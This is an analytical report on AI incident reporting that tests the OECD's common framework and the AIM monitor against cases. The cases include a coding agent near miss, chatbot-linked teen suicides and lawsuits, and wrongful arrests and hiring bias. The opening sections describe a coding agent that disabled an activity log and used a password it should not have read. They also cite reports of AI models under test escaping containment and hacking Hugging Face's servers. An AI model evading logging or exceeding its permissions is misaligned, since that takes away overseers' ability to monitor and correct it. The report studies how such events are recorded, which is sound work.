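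Several of the fields work well. The options for severity include "hazard" and "serious hazard", so the engineer can report the event without claiming that it caused harm. The submitter field has an option for people who work for the developer. "Research and development" is one of the business functions, and the highest level of autonomy, "human-out-of-the-loop", describes an agent that acts without anyone approving each step. An optional field is for steps to reproduce the event, which a developer is much better placed to provide than a member of the public.

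The type of harm is harder to fill in, because the field is mandatory and no harm occurred. The engineer has to name a harm that might have followed, and the field doesn't distinguish possible harm from actual harm. The severity field would usually make this clear, but reporters can select more than one option there too. If they select both "hazard" and "incident" for severity, and both "reputational" and "physical" for type of harm, a reader can't tell whether somebody got hurt or only the company's reputation suffered.

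Having "hazard" on the list doesn't guarantee that people will use it for near misses, either. On 5 December 2026, AIM recorded a romance scam in Taiwan in which bank staff and police recognised AI-generated photos and stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money. AIM labelled the event an incident, even though the harm was "narrowly averted" according to the explanation.

#### Deployment and the place of the event

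Breadth of deployment has four levels: a pilot project, such as use by a small group; narrow deployment, such as one company or city; broad deployment across a sector or country; and widespread deployment across several sectors or countries. None describes an undeployed system. The engineer can choose "other" and write "pre-release test", but someone in a hurry might choose "pilot project", which would make the near miss look like part of a trial with real users.

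If the company's own staff were already using the agent for their daily work, "narrow deployment" would be correct, but it would also be correct for a bakery's customer service chatbot. Breadth of deployment indicates roughly how many people a system affects, which is a poor guide to risk when a system has few users but can access a company's source code.

It can also be hard to say where an event took place. AIM has at least two entries on a 2026 breach in which OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists the business function as information security and the harm as economic and reputational. A later entry about OpenAI's response, the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), lists the function as "Research and development"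 and the harm as "Other". Both functions are defensible, because the event began in one company's research and ended on another's servers, but a search for either function would find only one of the entries.

#### No option for software agents

The task field has eight options besides "other", including recognising objects, forecasting, chatbots, content generation and planning. None covers acting on other software, such as running commands, logging in to accounts or changing files. The closest is probably "goal-driven organisation". The 2022 classification framework called this task "goal-driven *optimisation*" and used it to mean finding the best solution to a problem with a given measure of success. The OECD's examples included playing games, planning logistics and bidding in advertising auctions.

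AIM now uses this label for a wide range of systems. On 4 December 2026, AIM applied it to the agents that had escaped from test environments, to trading algorithms that Chinese regulators had linked to insider dealing, and to Tesla's self-driving cars. All three pursue goals, but someone looking for cases in which an agent misused a password would have to search through entries about trading software and cars.

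The six links have a similar gap, because none describes a system that works around its limits. "Direct cause" is the natural choice for the coding agent, since nobody told it to turn off the log. But the OECD defines a direct cause as a malfunction or erroneous output, and gives the example of a car that misreads a signal. The coding agent read its situation accurately and found an effective way to continue. The engineer could explain this in the text, but the category would still group the agent with the car, even though better perception might have prevented the crash and would not have stopped the agent.

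This was a bigger problem when people had to sort reports by hand. A language model can now read thousands of descriptions and pick out those in which an agent evaded its controls, much as AIM sorts the news. But it can only find what reporters wrote down, and they are more likely to mention something if the form has a category for it.

#### What investigators would need

The report should also help other companies prevent similar incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as the tools an agent has) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). An investigator would need the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools to work out which of these applied. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing initiatives,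 including the OECD's, don't systematically record this kind of information.

Comparing their list with the 29 fields largely supports this. The framework has checkboxes for training data, the model and the interaction of several AI systems. It has no field for the agent's tools, its permissions, the developer's standing instructions or the software that connects the model to everything else. The coding agent needed a password that it shouldn't have been able to read, so permissions are probably the most useful thing to report. The engineer would have to think to mention them under "description" or "additional information".

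Most of the timing would be missing too, because the framework records only the date of the first known occurrence. The Commission's template also includes the date of detection and an end date. For a near miss, the delay before anybody noticed can be among the most important facts. Here it was two hours, but the same report would be far more alarming if it had been three weeks.

The options in the field for actions taken are prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation. These describe what people did in response, but not which safeguard failed beforehand or what stopped the agent. In this case an attentive engineer stopped it, and another company couldn't rely on having one.

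Adding more fields would not solve all of this, because public sources often omit details such as how well safeguards performed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, with fields for an agent's tools, how the trouble began and whether a safeguard held. It rates AIM's coverage of such mechanisms as "not explicit". Kumar and his colleagues work for a software company, Anaconda, and are promoting their own registry, but the description is fair. However, they had to leave safeguard performance out of their statistics because too few of their sources covered it.

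The engineer has the information, but the mandatory fields might make it harder to share. Supporting material is mandatory, and for an internal event it will often consist of logs that the company considers confidential. The field accepts free text as well as links and files, so a written explanation would satisfy the requirement. The mandatory submitter field includes an email address, and none of the 29 fields lets the sender mark a report as confidential. An employee reporting against the company's wishes would mind this, though a company's safety team might not.

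### How far the sources explain the gaps

The most obvious explanation for the gaps is that the four sources mostly cover products in use. Recalls concern goods already on the market, and AIM depends on events that reach the news. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* describes the AI Incident Database as "dedicated to tracking realized harm from AI deployment", although the database also accepts near misses. The OECD's introduction to the framework also uses examples of harm from AI in use, starting with a woman who lost €830,000 to a scammer posing as Brad Pitt and going on to biased hiring software, a wrongful arrest and unequal health care.

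But two of the sources contained relevant fields. One of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies, shown in its *CSETv1 Charts*, has a question about whether the system had been deployed or sold to users. A second question covers tests by developers or researchers in controlled conditions, such as an isolated computer system, and a third covers their tests in conditions close to real use. Either of the last two could have flagged the coding agent's case as a test. An earlier taxonomy in the AI Incident Database had a field called "Harm nearly missed?", with 15 incidents marked as near misses, 41 as having caused harm and 44 as unclear. The large number of unclear cases lends some support to the OECD experts' view that near misses are hard to identify, at least from public reports.

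The 2022 classification framework also included a criterion, technical maturity, that would have separated a laboratory event from one involving a released product. In a two-page summary of the framework, the OECD (2022) lists it alongside breadth of deployment. Technical maturity has nine levels, adapted from a NASA scale, which run from basic research through laboratory prototypes to a finished system in normal operation. The common reporting framework includes breadth of deployment but not maturity.

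Maturity may be missing because the OECD had marked it as a feature to record only where objective and consistent information was available. The survey results weaken this explanation, because respondents showed high agreement about maturity for six of the seven systems but about the level of autonomy for only one, and autonomy is among the 29 fields. However, most of the systems were established products, so their maturity may have been unusually easy to judge.

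In 2022 the OECD distinguished AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", and said which dimensions applied to each. All five apply in the field, but only data and input, AI model, and task and output apply in the lab. The OECD kept a fifth of the candidate fields in those three dimensions (six of 30) and a third in the other two (seven of 21), which are people and planet, and economic context.

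The OECD was designing a short form for a broad public, and its experts discussed the drafts between February and October 2024, before AI agents had caused much trouble. Nothing here suggests that it deliberately excluded laboratories. The sources explain part of the gap, but the OECD's preference for shared, easily answered fields probably explains more, since it could have copied some of the missing questions.

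### What the OECD leaves to others

The framework's limited purpose answers some of these objections. Perset and colleagues say that it mainly defines a data format, and that anyone who builds a reporting system around it may make more fields mandatory. They intend it to complement national schemes, not replace them. They also say further guidelines may help in particular regions or contexts, for example to obtain information about causes and mitigations from "specific actors with privileged access". A frontier developer reporting on its own model is such an actor.

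This is a reasonable division of labour. A regulator that receives reports from AI companies could require the date, the system's version and the relevant logs, while a consumer hotline using the same format could leave them optional. Researchers could still compare the core fields that both sets of reports share. The arrangement depends on regulators writing the extra rules, and whether they have adopted even the basic fields is a separate question.

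Local additions work less well for the lists of options. If one country added "software agent" to its list of tasks and another added "autonomous tool use", each would record its own incidents better. But neither category exists in the common format, so both would probably become "other" when the countries exchanged data. International comparison is the main reason to have a common framework, so the OECD needs to add missing categories centrally.

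Sidhu and colleagues explain why any such list is hard to maintain. Categories based on technology go out of date, and more and more cases end up under "other", but repeatedly revising the list breaks comparisons between years. The OECD knew in 2022 that it would need to review its list of tasks regularly and add new types of application. Content generation was only an example of a combined system in 2022, but it is now a separate task in the 29 fields.

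Adding a task for software agents in the same way would barely weaken the comparison, because every existing option could keep its meaning. Someone would have to review the older entries under "other" and "goal-driven organisation", but the OECD is already reclassifying AIM's older entries for a different reason. A seventh link, for systems that evade their controls, would be just as easy to add. Information about tools, permissions and safeguards would fit better in the extra guidelines, since few people outside the company could supply it.

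Developers may not have that information on the first day either. Sidhu and colleagues suggest making some hard questions optional or leaving them for a follow-up report, as the Commission does with root causes. The OECD plans to let people add to existing reports in AIM as well as submit new ones. An engineer could then report the disabled log at once and explain a month later how the agent got the password.

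## A consumer harm: chatbots and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI disputes this. A monitor built from news stories should handle cases like *Raine v. OpenAI* well, because the harm was severe, the product is famous, and the family wanted people to know.

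### How the case became public

Matthew and Maria Raine didn't know their son was in crisis until after he died. According to WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, they looked through his phone and found long conversations with ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database dates his first use of the chatbot to late 2024 and his first conversations about suicidal thoughts to January 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT validated those thoughts and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family.

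The BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI* (2025) reports that they filed their suit in California's Superior Court on 26 August. AIM's first entry is dated the next day, four and a half months after the death. Before the suit, the public record contained nothing for AIM to detect. The case became public because the conversations were still on the phone, the parents could open it, and they were willing to go to court over something very private.

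Other families have had a harder time. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes Mathias Habib, 15, who died in Lebanon in April 2026. The security forces examined his devices, and his family heard nothing for three months. If parents never see the conversations, they may never connect a death with a chatbot.

After the Raines sued, Matthew Raine gave written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), to a US Senate subcommittee in September, and other families brought their own suits. A California court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among the cases that the courts considered handling together. By December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal, one judge in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product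 or a service, because liability law is stricter for products.

### One death, several entries

At least four AIM entries cover Adam Raine's death:

- the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), from 27 August 2025, about the lawsuit;
- the OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025), from 16 September, about the Senate hearing, which also covers the death of another teenager;
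- the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), from 25 November, about OpenAI's reply that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help;
- the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), from 20 April 2026, about his mother's campaign for a law to protect minors.

Each stage of the story came long after AIM's four-day window had closed, and the merging step failed to match it with the earlier entries. The AI Incident Database's *Adam Raine* page lists one incident with nine reports. Its editors dated the incident to the day of the death and recorded the lawsuit date separately, so a chart of their data would put the incident in the right month.

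The three AIM entries that are only about Adam Raine agree on the essentials but differ in other details.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death; psychological | Death | Death; psychological |
| People affected | Children | Children; consumers | Children; consumers |
| Industry | Consumer services; healthcare, drugs and biotechnology | Consumer services | Media, social platforms and marketing |
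| Task | Chatbots; content generation | Chatbots | Chatbots; content generation |

A search for children's deaths involving chatbots would find all three entries. A search for healthcare incidents would find only the first, and a search for media and social platforms would find only the last. The November entry also includes an unrelated article about how American retailers were advertising to AI shopping tools.

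### Which fields the case fills

Someone could fill in about half of the framework's 29 fields from a newspaper report in a few minutes. The country, the system, its version (GPT-4o) and the developer are known. The severity, the type and amount of harm, and the group affected are clear. The task field includes "Chatbots" as an option. The lawsuit can be listed as supporting material, and OpenAI's promise of stronger safety measures can go under actions taken. These fields suit a known product that has allegedly harmed an identifiable person.

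The mandatory field on how the system relates to the event is harder to fill in. The Raines' account fits "direct cause", "contributing factor" or "failure to act", while OpenAI's fits "overreliance and intentional misuse". Much of the lawsuit is about which account is right. None of the 29 fields records whether a claim is in dispute, so the categories alone would show only which account the reporter believed.

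AIM has the same difficulty with its labels, because an event counts as an incident only if the system led to harm. The language models labelled most articles in the OECD's November entry as incidents, and several of their explanations describe ChatGPT's part in the death as established. But they labelled a Japanese news agency's report on the same court filing "Complementary Information", noting that the system's involvement was disputed. The AI Incident Database avoids much of this problem by defining an incident as an *alleged* harm or near harm, as Mengesha and colleagues note.

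The date of the first known occurrence is also ambiguous, since it could be the date of the first worrying conversation or of the death three months later. The framework has no field for how long someone used the system, which may matter a great deal here because chatbots' safeguards can weaken over long conversations. Reporters can include this in a free-text description, but they may not think to.

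### From 77 entries to three cases

The Raine case is well documented, but a health ministry would also want to know whether such harms are becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method for separating harm from exposure on this question. The method starts by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, what counts as harm and over what period. They took conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025.

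They began with the incident databases. AIM has no bulk download, so they downloaded its data in batches of up to 100 entries, filtering by country, type of harm and the system's task. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Taken at face value, these counts would mean the problem had grown almost tenfold in a year.

They then removed duplicates and composite narratives, which left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. One of the three was a murder-suicide, so they counted four harms for 2025.

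A second entry about the same death always makes the count too high. Cases that go to court are especially prone to duplication because each stage of a lawsuit makes news, so the families most determined to get a hearing will tend to have the most entries.

A report that combines several cases can make the incident count too high or too low. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) covers seven lawsuits and four suicides in one entry, so anyone counting entries would count four deaths as one. But a newspaper feature on chatbots and mental health may report no new case and still add one to the total.

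Both faults can affect the same story. The entry about the seven lawsuits is dated 6 November 2025. Five days later AIM created another, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), also about seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, very probably the same ones. Three more entries that month combined several cases: *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action* (2025), *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) and *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence* (2025). With the November entry on the Raine case, that makes at least six entries in under three weeks, and nobody could work out from that count how many people had been harmed.

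Researchers could still compare one year with another if these faults inflated the count by the same factor every year. But AIM had eight entries for each individual case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025, so most of the apparent tenfold rise came from extra entries about the same cases and from stories about the trend.

The cleaned figures aren't reliable either. Deleting a composite entry also removes the cases of the people it covers, unless they have their own entries. The AI Incident Database yielded six individual cases for 2025, twice as many as AIM, which suggests that the cleaning removed some real cases or that AIM never recorded them. With only one case in 2024, finding one more from that year would have halved the growth rate.

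Human editors didn't prevent the problem with composites. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry in the AI Incident Database represented. Their estimate for the 12 matching entries for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, up from two the year before. Almost all the increase came from two composites, one about OpenAI's own figures on users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

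### Estimating the number of harmful conversations

Neither database has the data to answer the question, because most harmful conversations are never reported in the news. If a chatbot responds badly to someone who then closes the app and phones a friend, the conversation counts as a harm in the study, but no journalist will hear of it.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources, the most important being figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported how often different models gave "undesired" responses in a set of challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from these results that ChatGPT's default model failed about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20%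 in August and September, and 8% from October.

The calculation is easiest to follow for the first and last months. The table gives weekly figures, rounded.

| Step | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Users in the US (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| US users of all chatbots, based on ChatGPT's share of web traffic | 34 million | 243 million |
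| Relevant conversations (0.15% of users) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 8% |
| Harmful conversations | 31,000 | 29,000 |

Mengesha and colleagues had no data for the months between, so they assumed steady growth and added up the monthly totals. They estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million were harmful, and about 12 million in 2025, of which about 4 million were harmful.

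These totals depend on some large assumptions:

- The 0.15% comes from one company at one time, but the estimate applies it to every chatbot and to all 24 months.
- It is a share of users, and the estimate treats each of them as having one relevant conversation a week. Some people have several, and one long conversation can count in more than one week.
- OpenAI chose challenging conversations for its test, so the models may do better in ordinary ones. They may also do worse in very long ones.
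- There were no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an extrapolation.

The true totals could easily be several times higher or lower. They also count conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, and most of the people in those conversations will not have gone on to harm themselves. Comparing the 4 million directly with AIM's three cases therefore doesn't show what share of serious harms AIM misses. That would require the number of people who were seriously harmed after such a conversation, which the study doesn't estimate.

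### Allowing for exposure

By these estimates, harmful conversations increased by a factor of about 1.7 (4 million divided by 2.4 million). Relevant conversations, which are the exposure here, increased by a factor of 3. The harm per relevant conversation is one divided by the other:

- 2024: 2.4 million ÷ 4 million = 60%
- 2025: 4 million ÷ 12 million = 33%

The rate in 2025 was therefore about 55% of the rate in 2024. Someone who turned to a chatbot in a crisis was less likely to get a harmful response, but the number of harmful responses still rose because many more people in crisis used chatbots.

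This ratio depends on fewer assumptions than the totals do. If the true share of users with such conversations was 0.05% instead of 0.15%, both years' totals would shrink by two thirds and the ratio would stay the same. The same goes for the share of users who live in the US. The ratio does depend on OpenAI's test results and on whether other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. Other companies had roughly a third of the traffic in 2025. If their chatbots had kept failing 60% of the time, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be about 42%, or 0.7 of the 2024 level, which is a considerably smaller improvement.

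Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern of rising exposure and falling harm per exposure "mitigating". They would have called it "escalating" if both had risen. To test how firm the result was, they ran a simulation with randomly drawn values, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a probability of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable (a trend too flat to call) and 9.8% for escalating.

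Those probabilities look more precise than they are, because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. The simulation also draws the harm and exposure figures independently, even though the harm figures were calculated from the exposure figures. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out, so the simulation may overstate that part of the uncertainty. It also can't account for the possibility that OpenAI's tests were a poor guide to real conversations. The evidence supports little more than the conclusion that harm per conversation is probably falling, with a substantial chance that the data can't settle the question.

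An average over all users may also hide what is happening to teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities, had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but such services are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with whatever the user thinks. If these services were getting worse while ChatGPT improved, the overall figure could still fall. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for these services.

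On the study's assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 145,000 in July 2025, then fell to 29,000 by December as newer models replaced GPT-4o. The yearly totals hide this fall, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single year. AIM's first entry on the Raine case appeared at the end of August, and at least six entries on chatbots and suicide date from November, when the estimated number of harmful conversations had already dropped by about four fifths. Some delay is natural because families need time to find the conversations and hire lawyers. But a minister watching AIM's counts that autumn would have thought the problem seemed to be getting worse very fast.

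The common reporting framework wouldn't correct this, even if every report were complete. Its field closest to a measure of exposure is breadth of deployment, and ChatGPT would be in the top category, "widespread", in both years, even though the number of relevant conversations tripled.

Journalists also became more interested in the subject. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that incident counts are rising partly because of closer media scrutiny. Atherton (2026) later reviewed the database's new records in *AI Incident Roundup* and put nine of 109 in a category for chatbots, companions and self-harm. That share accurately describes what the editors added in three months, including some records of events from the year before, but it is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

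AIM picked up this type of harm quickly once the first family went to court, and it has continued to document prominent cases, such as the lawsuit in the OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026). A regulator could reasonably open an inquiry based on those entries, but it would have to ask the companies how often their chatbots fail people in a crisis. OpenAI has published some of these rates, but by May 2026 Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

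## A discrimination harm: wrongful arrests and hiring software

In January 2020, facial recognition software wrongly identified Robert Williams as a shoplifting suspect, and he spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail. Derek Mobley has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use hiring software from Workday, and says that every one of them rejected him. Both men are Black, and both sued. Williams's case has one victim, one date and one false match, whereas no single rejection shows whether software discriminated against Mobley.

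### Wrongful arrests

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a large set of photographs and find the most likely matches. In Williams's case, it flagged his driving licence photo. Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024). The city also agreed to change how its police use the technology, and The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests. So Detroit Is Making Changes* (2024) describes that commitment.

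Newer cases are still in court. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. In September 2026, she sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her central allegation, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), is that police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest, without corroborating evidence.

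A federal judge in Kentucky addressed the same issue in November 2026. Police there had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. Under the police department's policy, face recognition matches were only leads. The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit proceed, but no court has yet found that the detective relied on the match alone.

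The common reporting framework handles the cause of such an arrest fairly well. A reporter can choose "direct cause" for the false match and "overreliance" for the officer who didn't check it, and both usually contribute to the arrest.

### Bias in hiring software

One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and gives the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The applicant gets an interview, a rejection or no reply.

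Mobley's remaining case rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that an apparently neutral practice can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Suppose 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 equally qualified people over 40 apply for similar jobs, and the software recommends 30% of the younger group but only 20% of the older one. It then passes over 800 older applicants, 100 more than it would have at the younger group's rate. Nobody can tell which 100 of the 800 would otherwise have been recommended. All 800 have had the same experience, and only someone with the results and ages of both groups could discover the disparity.

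Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim continue. Her order of 16 May 2025, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California), allowed him to notify other people aged 40 and over who had applied since September 2020, so that they could join the age claim. Workday had warned that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed.

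In June 2026 she let most of the case proceed again. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that this included a claim that the software filters people out by "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, which could affect people with disabilities or illnesses. In September the plaintiffs asked for a full class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

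Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's recent arguments, which show how hard the pattern is to establish. The company says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because people join a lawsuit like this after many rejections and so would report rejections from both kinds of employer. A proper test would compare rejection rates by age at the two kinds of employer, but Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages. If so, nearly four years of litigation have not produced the figures needed for the simple calculation above.

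### How AIM labelled the two kinds of case

The OECD's *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026) is an AIM entry on Robert Dillon, whom police wrongly arrested over an attempt to lure a child more than 300 miles away. The OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) covers three wrongful arrests and a settlement in 2024, so it almost certainly includes Williams. AIM has at least three entries on the Workday lawsuit:

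- the OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuits Over AI-Powered Discriminatory Hiring Practices* (2025), from 23 May 2025;
- the OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025), from 12 August 2025;
- the OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), from 22 June 2026.

| | Dillon | Three Detroit arrests | Workday (three entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
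| Label | Incident | Hazard | Incident |
| People affected | General public | General public | Consumers |
| Harm | Rights; psychological; reputational | Rights; psychological; reputational | Rights; economic; in 2025 also psychological and reputational |
| AI principles | Fairness; accountability | Fairness; human rights | Fairness; human rights; in 2025 also several others |

The labels are nearly the reverse of what the evidence supports. Detroit police wrongly arrested three people, and AIM's own summary reports this, but the explanation for the "hazard" label is that "no direct or indirect harm has been reported". The Workday allegations are unproven, but AIM treats them as harm that has happened. The explanation from June 2026 cites the judge's ruling as evidence, although the ruling only allowed the claims to continue.

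The Detroit label is probably an isolated error, since its explanation is mostly about privacy and surveillance. AIM labelled another Detroit arrest an incident in the OECD's *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023). A more common error seems to be treating an allegation as fact. The OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) attributes LaDonna Crutchfield's arrest to the software in its title, although its summary mentions that police dispute that the software was involved.

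The August 2025 entry also includes two articles about surveys of AI agents at work, which are unrelated to the lawsuit. AIM's language models correctly classified both as describing neither an incident nor a hazard, but the articles remained in the entry.

### Rights and affected groups

The framework has three fields that should help with discrimination: effects on human rights, the relevant OECD principles, and the groups affected.

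The human rights field is a checkbox that a reporter could reasonably tick for either case, but it doesn't record which right is involved. A wrongful arrest takes away someone's liberty whether or not the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, whereas the Workday case is entirely about unequal treatment.

"Fairness" is closer to a label for discrimination, and AIM applied it to all five entries in the table. But AIM also applied it to the OECD's *Eightfold AI Sued for Secretly Profiling Job Applicants with AI* (2026), which describes a lawsuit under credit reporting and consumer protection laws. The summary of Dillon's case doesn't suggest that his race or age played a part, either. A search for "fairness" would therefore find the discrimination cases along with many others.

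The biggest gap is in the framework's list of affected groups, which names consumers, children and workers, among others, but no group defined by race, sex or disability. A reporter can record that an applicant was a consumer or a worker, but has to use the free text to say that the software allegedly disadvantaged Black applicants, which is the central fact in a discrimination case.

The AI Incident Database does name such groups. Its entry on Williams, *Incident 74*, lists him and "Black people in Detroit" as allegedly harmed. Its *Workday* page names African-Americans, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

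Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) developed another set of categories in *From Incidents to Insights* by reading 962 incidents in that database. A "participant" is someone who has to deal with AI because of something else they are doing, such as applying for a job. A "vulnerable individual" suffers harm because of a protected characteristic. An incident can belong to several categories, so Mobley could be both a participant and a vulnerable individual. These terms describe his position better than "consumer" does, since he bought nothing from Workday and didn't choose its software.

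AIM's summaries contain some of the missing information. They mention race, age and disability in the Workday case, and describe Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman arrested in Detroit, as Black. But a search of the summaries would miss any entry that doesn't name the affected group.

### Dates and numbers

The date of first known occurrence is easy to fill in for an arrest, but it can be much earlier than the date of AIM's entry. AIM created the Detroit entry in April 2026, more than six years after Williams's arrest. Lipps appears to be the Tennessee grandmother in the OECD's *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026), which dates from May 2026, ten months after her arrest.

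The AI Incident Database dates the case of Trevis Williams, another man whom police jailed after an alleged false match, to the day of his arrest. But its collective entry on wrongful arrests gives the wrong years for Robert Williams, putting his arrest in 2022 instead of 2020 and his settlement in 2023 instead of 2024.

The Workday case has no clearly correct date. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, the AI Incident Database uses 3 June 2019, and the age claim starts in September 2020. Each employer also decides whether to switch the features on, so any discrimination could have begun on a different day at each company. Start and end dates for the disputed period would be more informative than a single date.

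The amount of harm is even harder to state. The figures in the lawsuit include one original plaintiff, more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and the "millions" whom Workday says the proposed classes would cover. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) adds that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. None of these figures is the number of people harmed. Many of the 356 million applications came from the same people, and Workday argues that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

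AIM often groups wrongful arrests together, although they should be easier to count. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) puts at least eight in one entry. Woodruff's arrest has its own entry and may well also be among the three in the Detroit entry. Composite and duplicate entries therefore distort this count, as they did for chatbots.

### A study of labour harms

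*Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) tested whether policymakers could use AIM and the AI Incident Database to find harms to workers. It used data taken from both on 1 August 2024, before AIM changed its method.

Ledford selected AIM entries from the United States since January 2023 that listed workers as affected, and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. AIM marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its entries, so about 210 concerned events that hadn't happened.

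The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", and then read the results. The searches matched more than 120 incidents, of which 57 involved harm or risk that AI had already brought to people's work. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 21 of the 44 that matched "hiring" were. Some of the other 23 were about AI companies' own staff.

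The 600 came from an automatic label and included forecasts, whereas Ledford chose the 57 by hand and excluded speculation, so the two totals don't show that AIM found ten times as many labour harms.

"Workers" was the only relevant term that Ledford found in AIM, and it covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and engineers under pressure to build it. The entries were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes had attracted heavy coverage. Ledford had to create 33 new labels, including recruitment decisions, gender inequity and racial inequity, to describe how incidents in the AI Incident Database affected workers.

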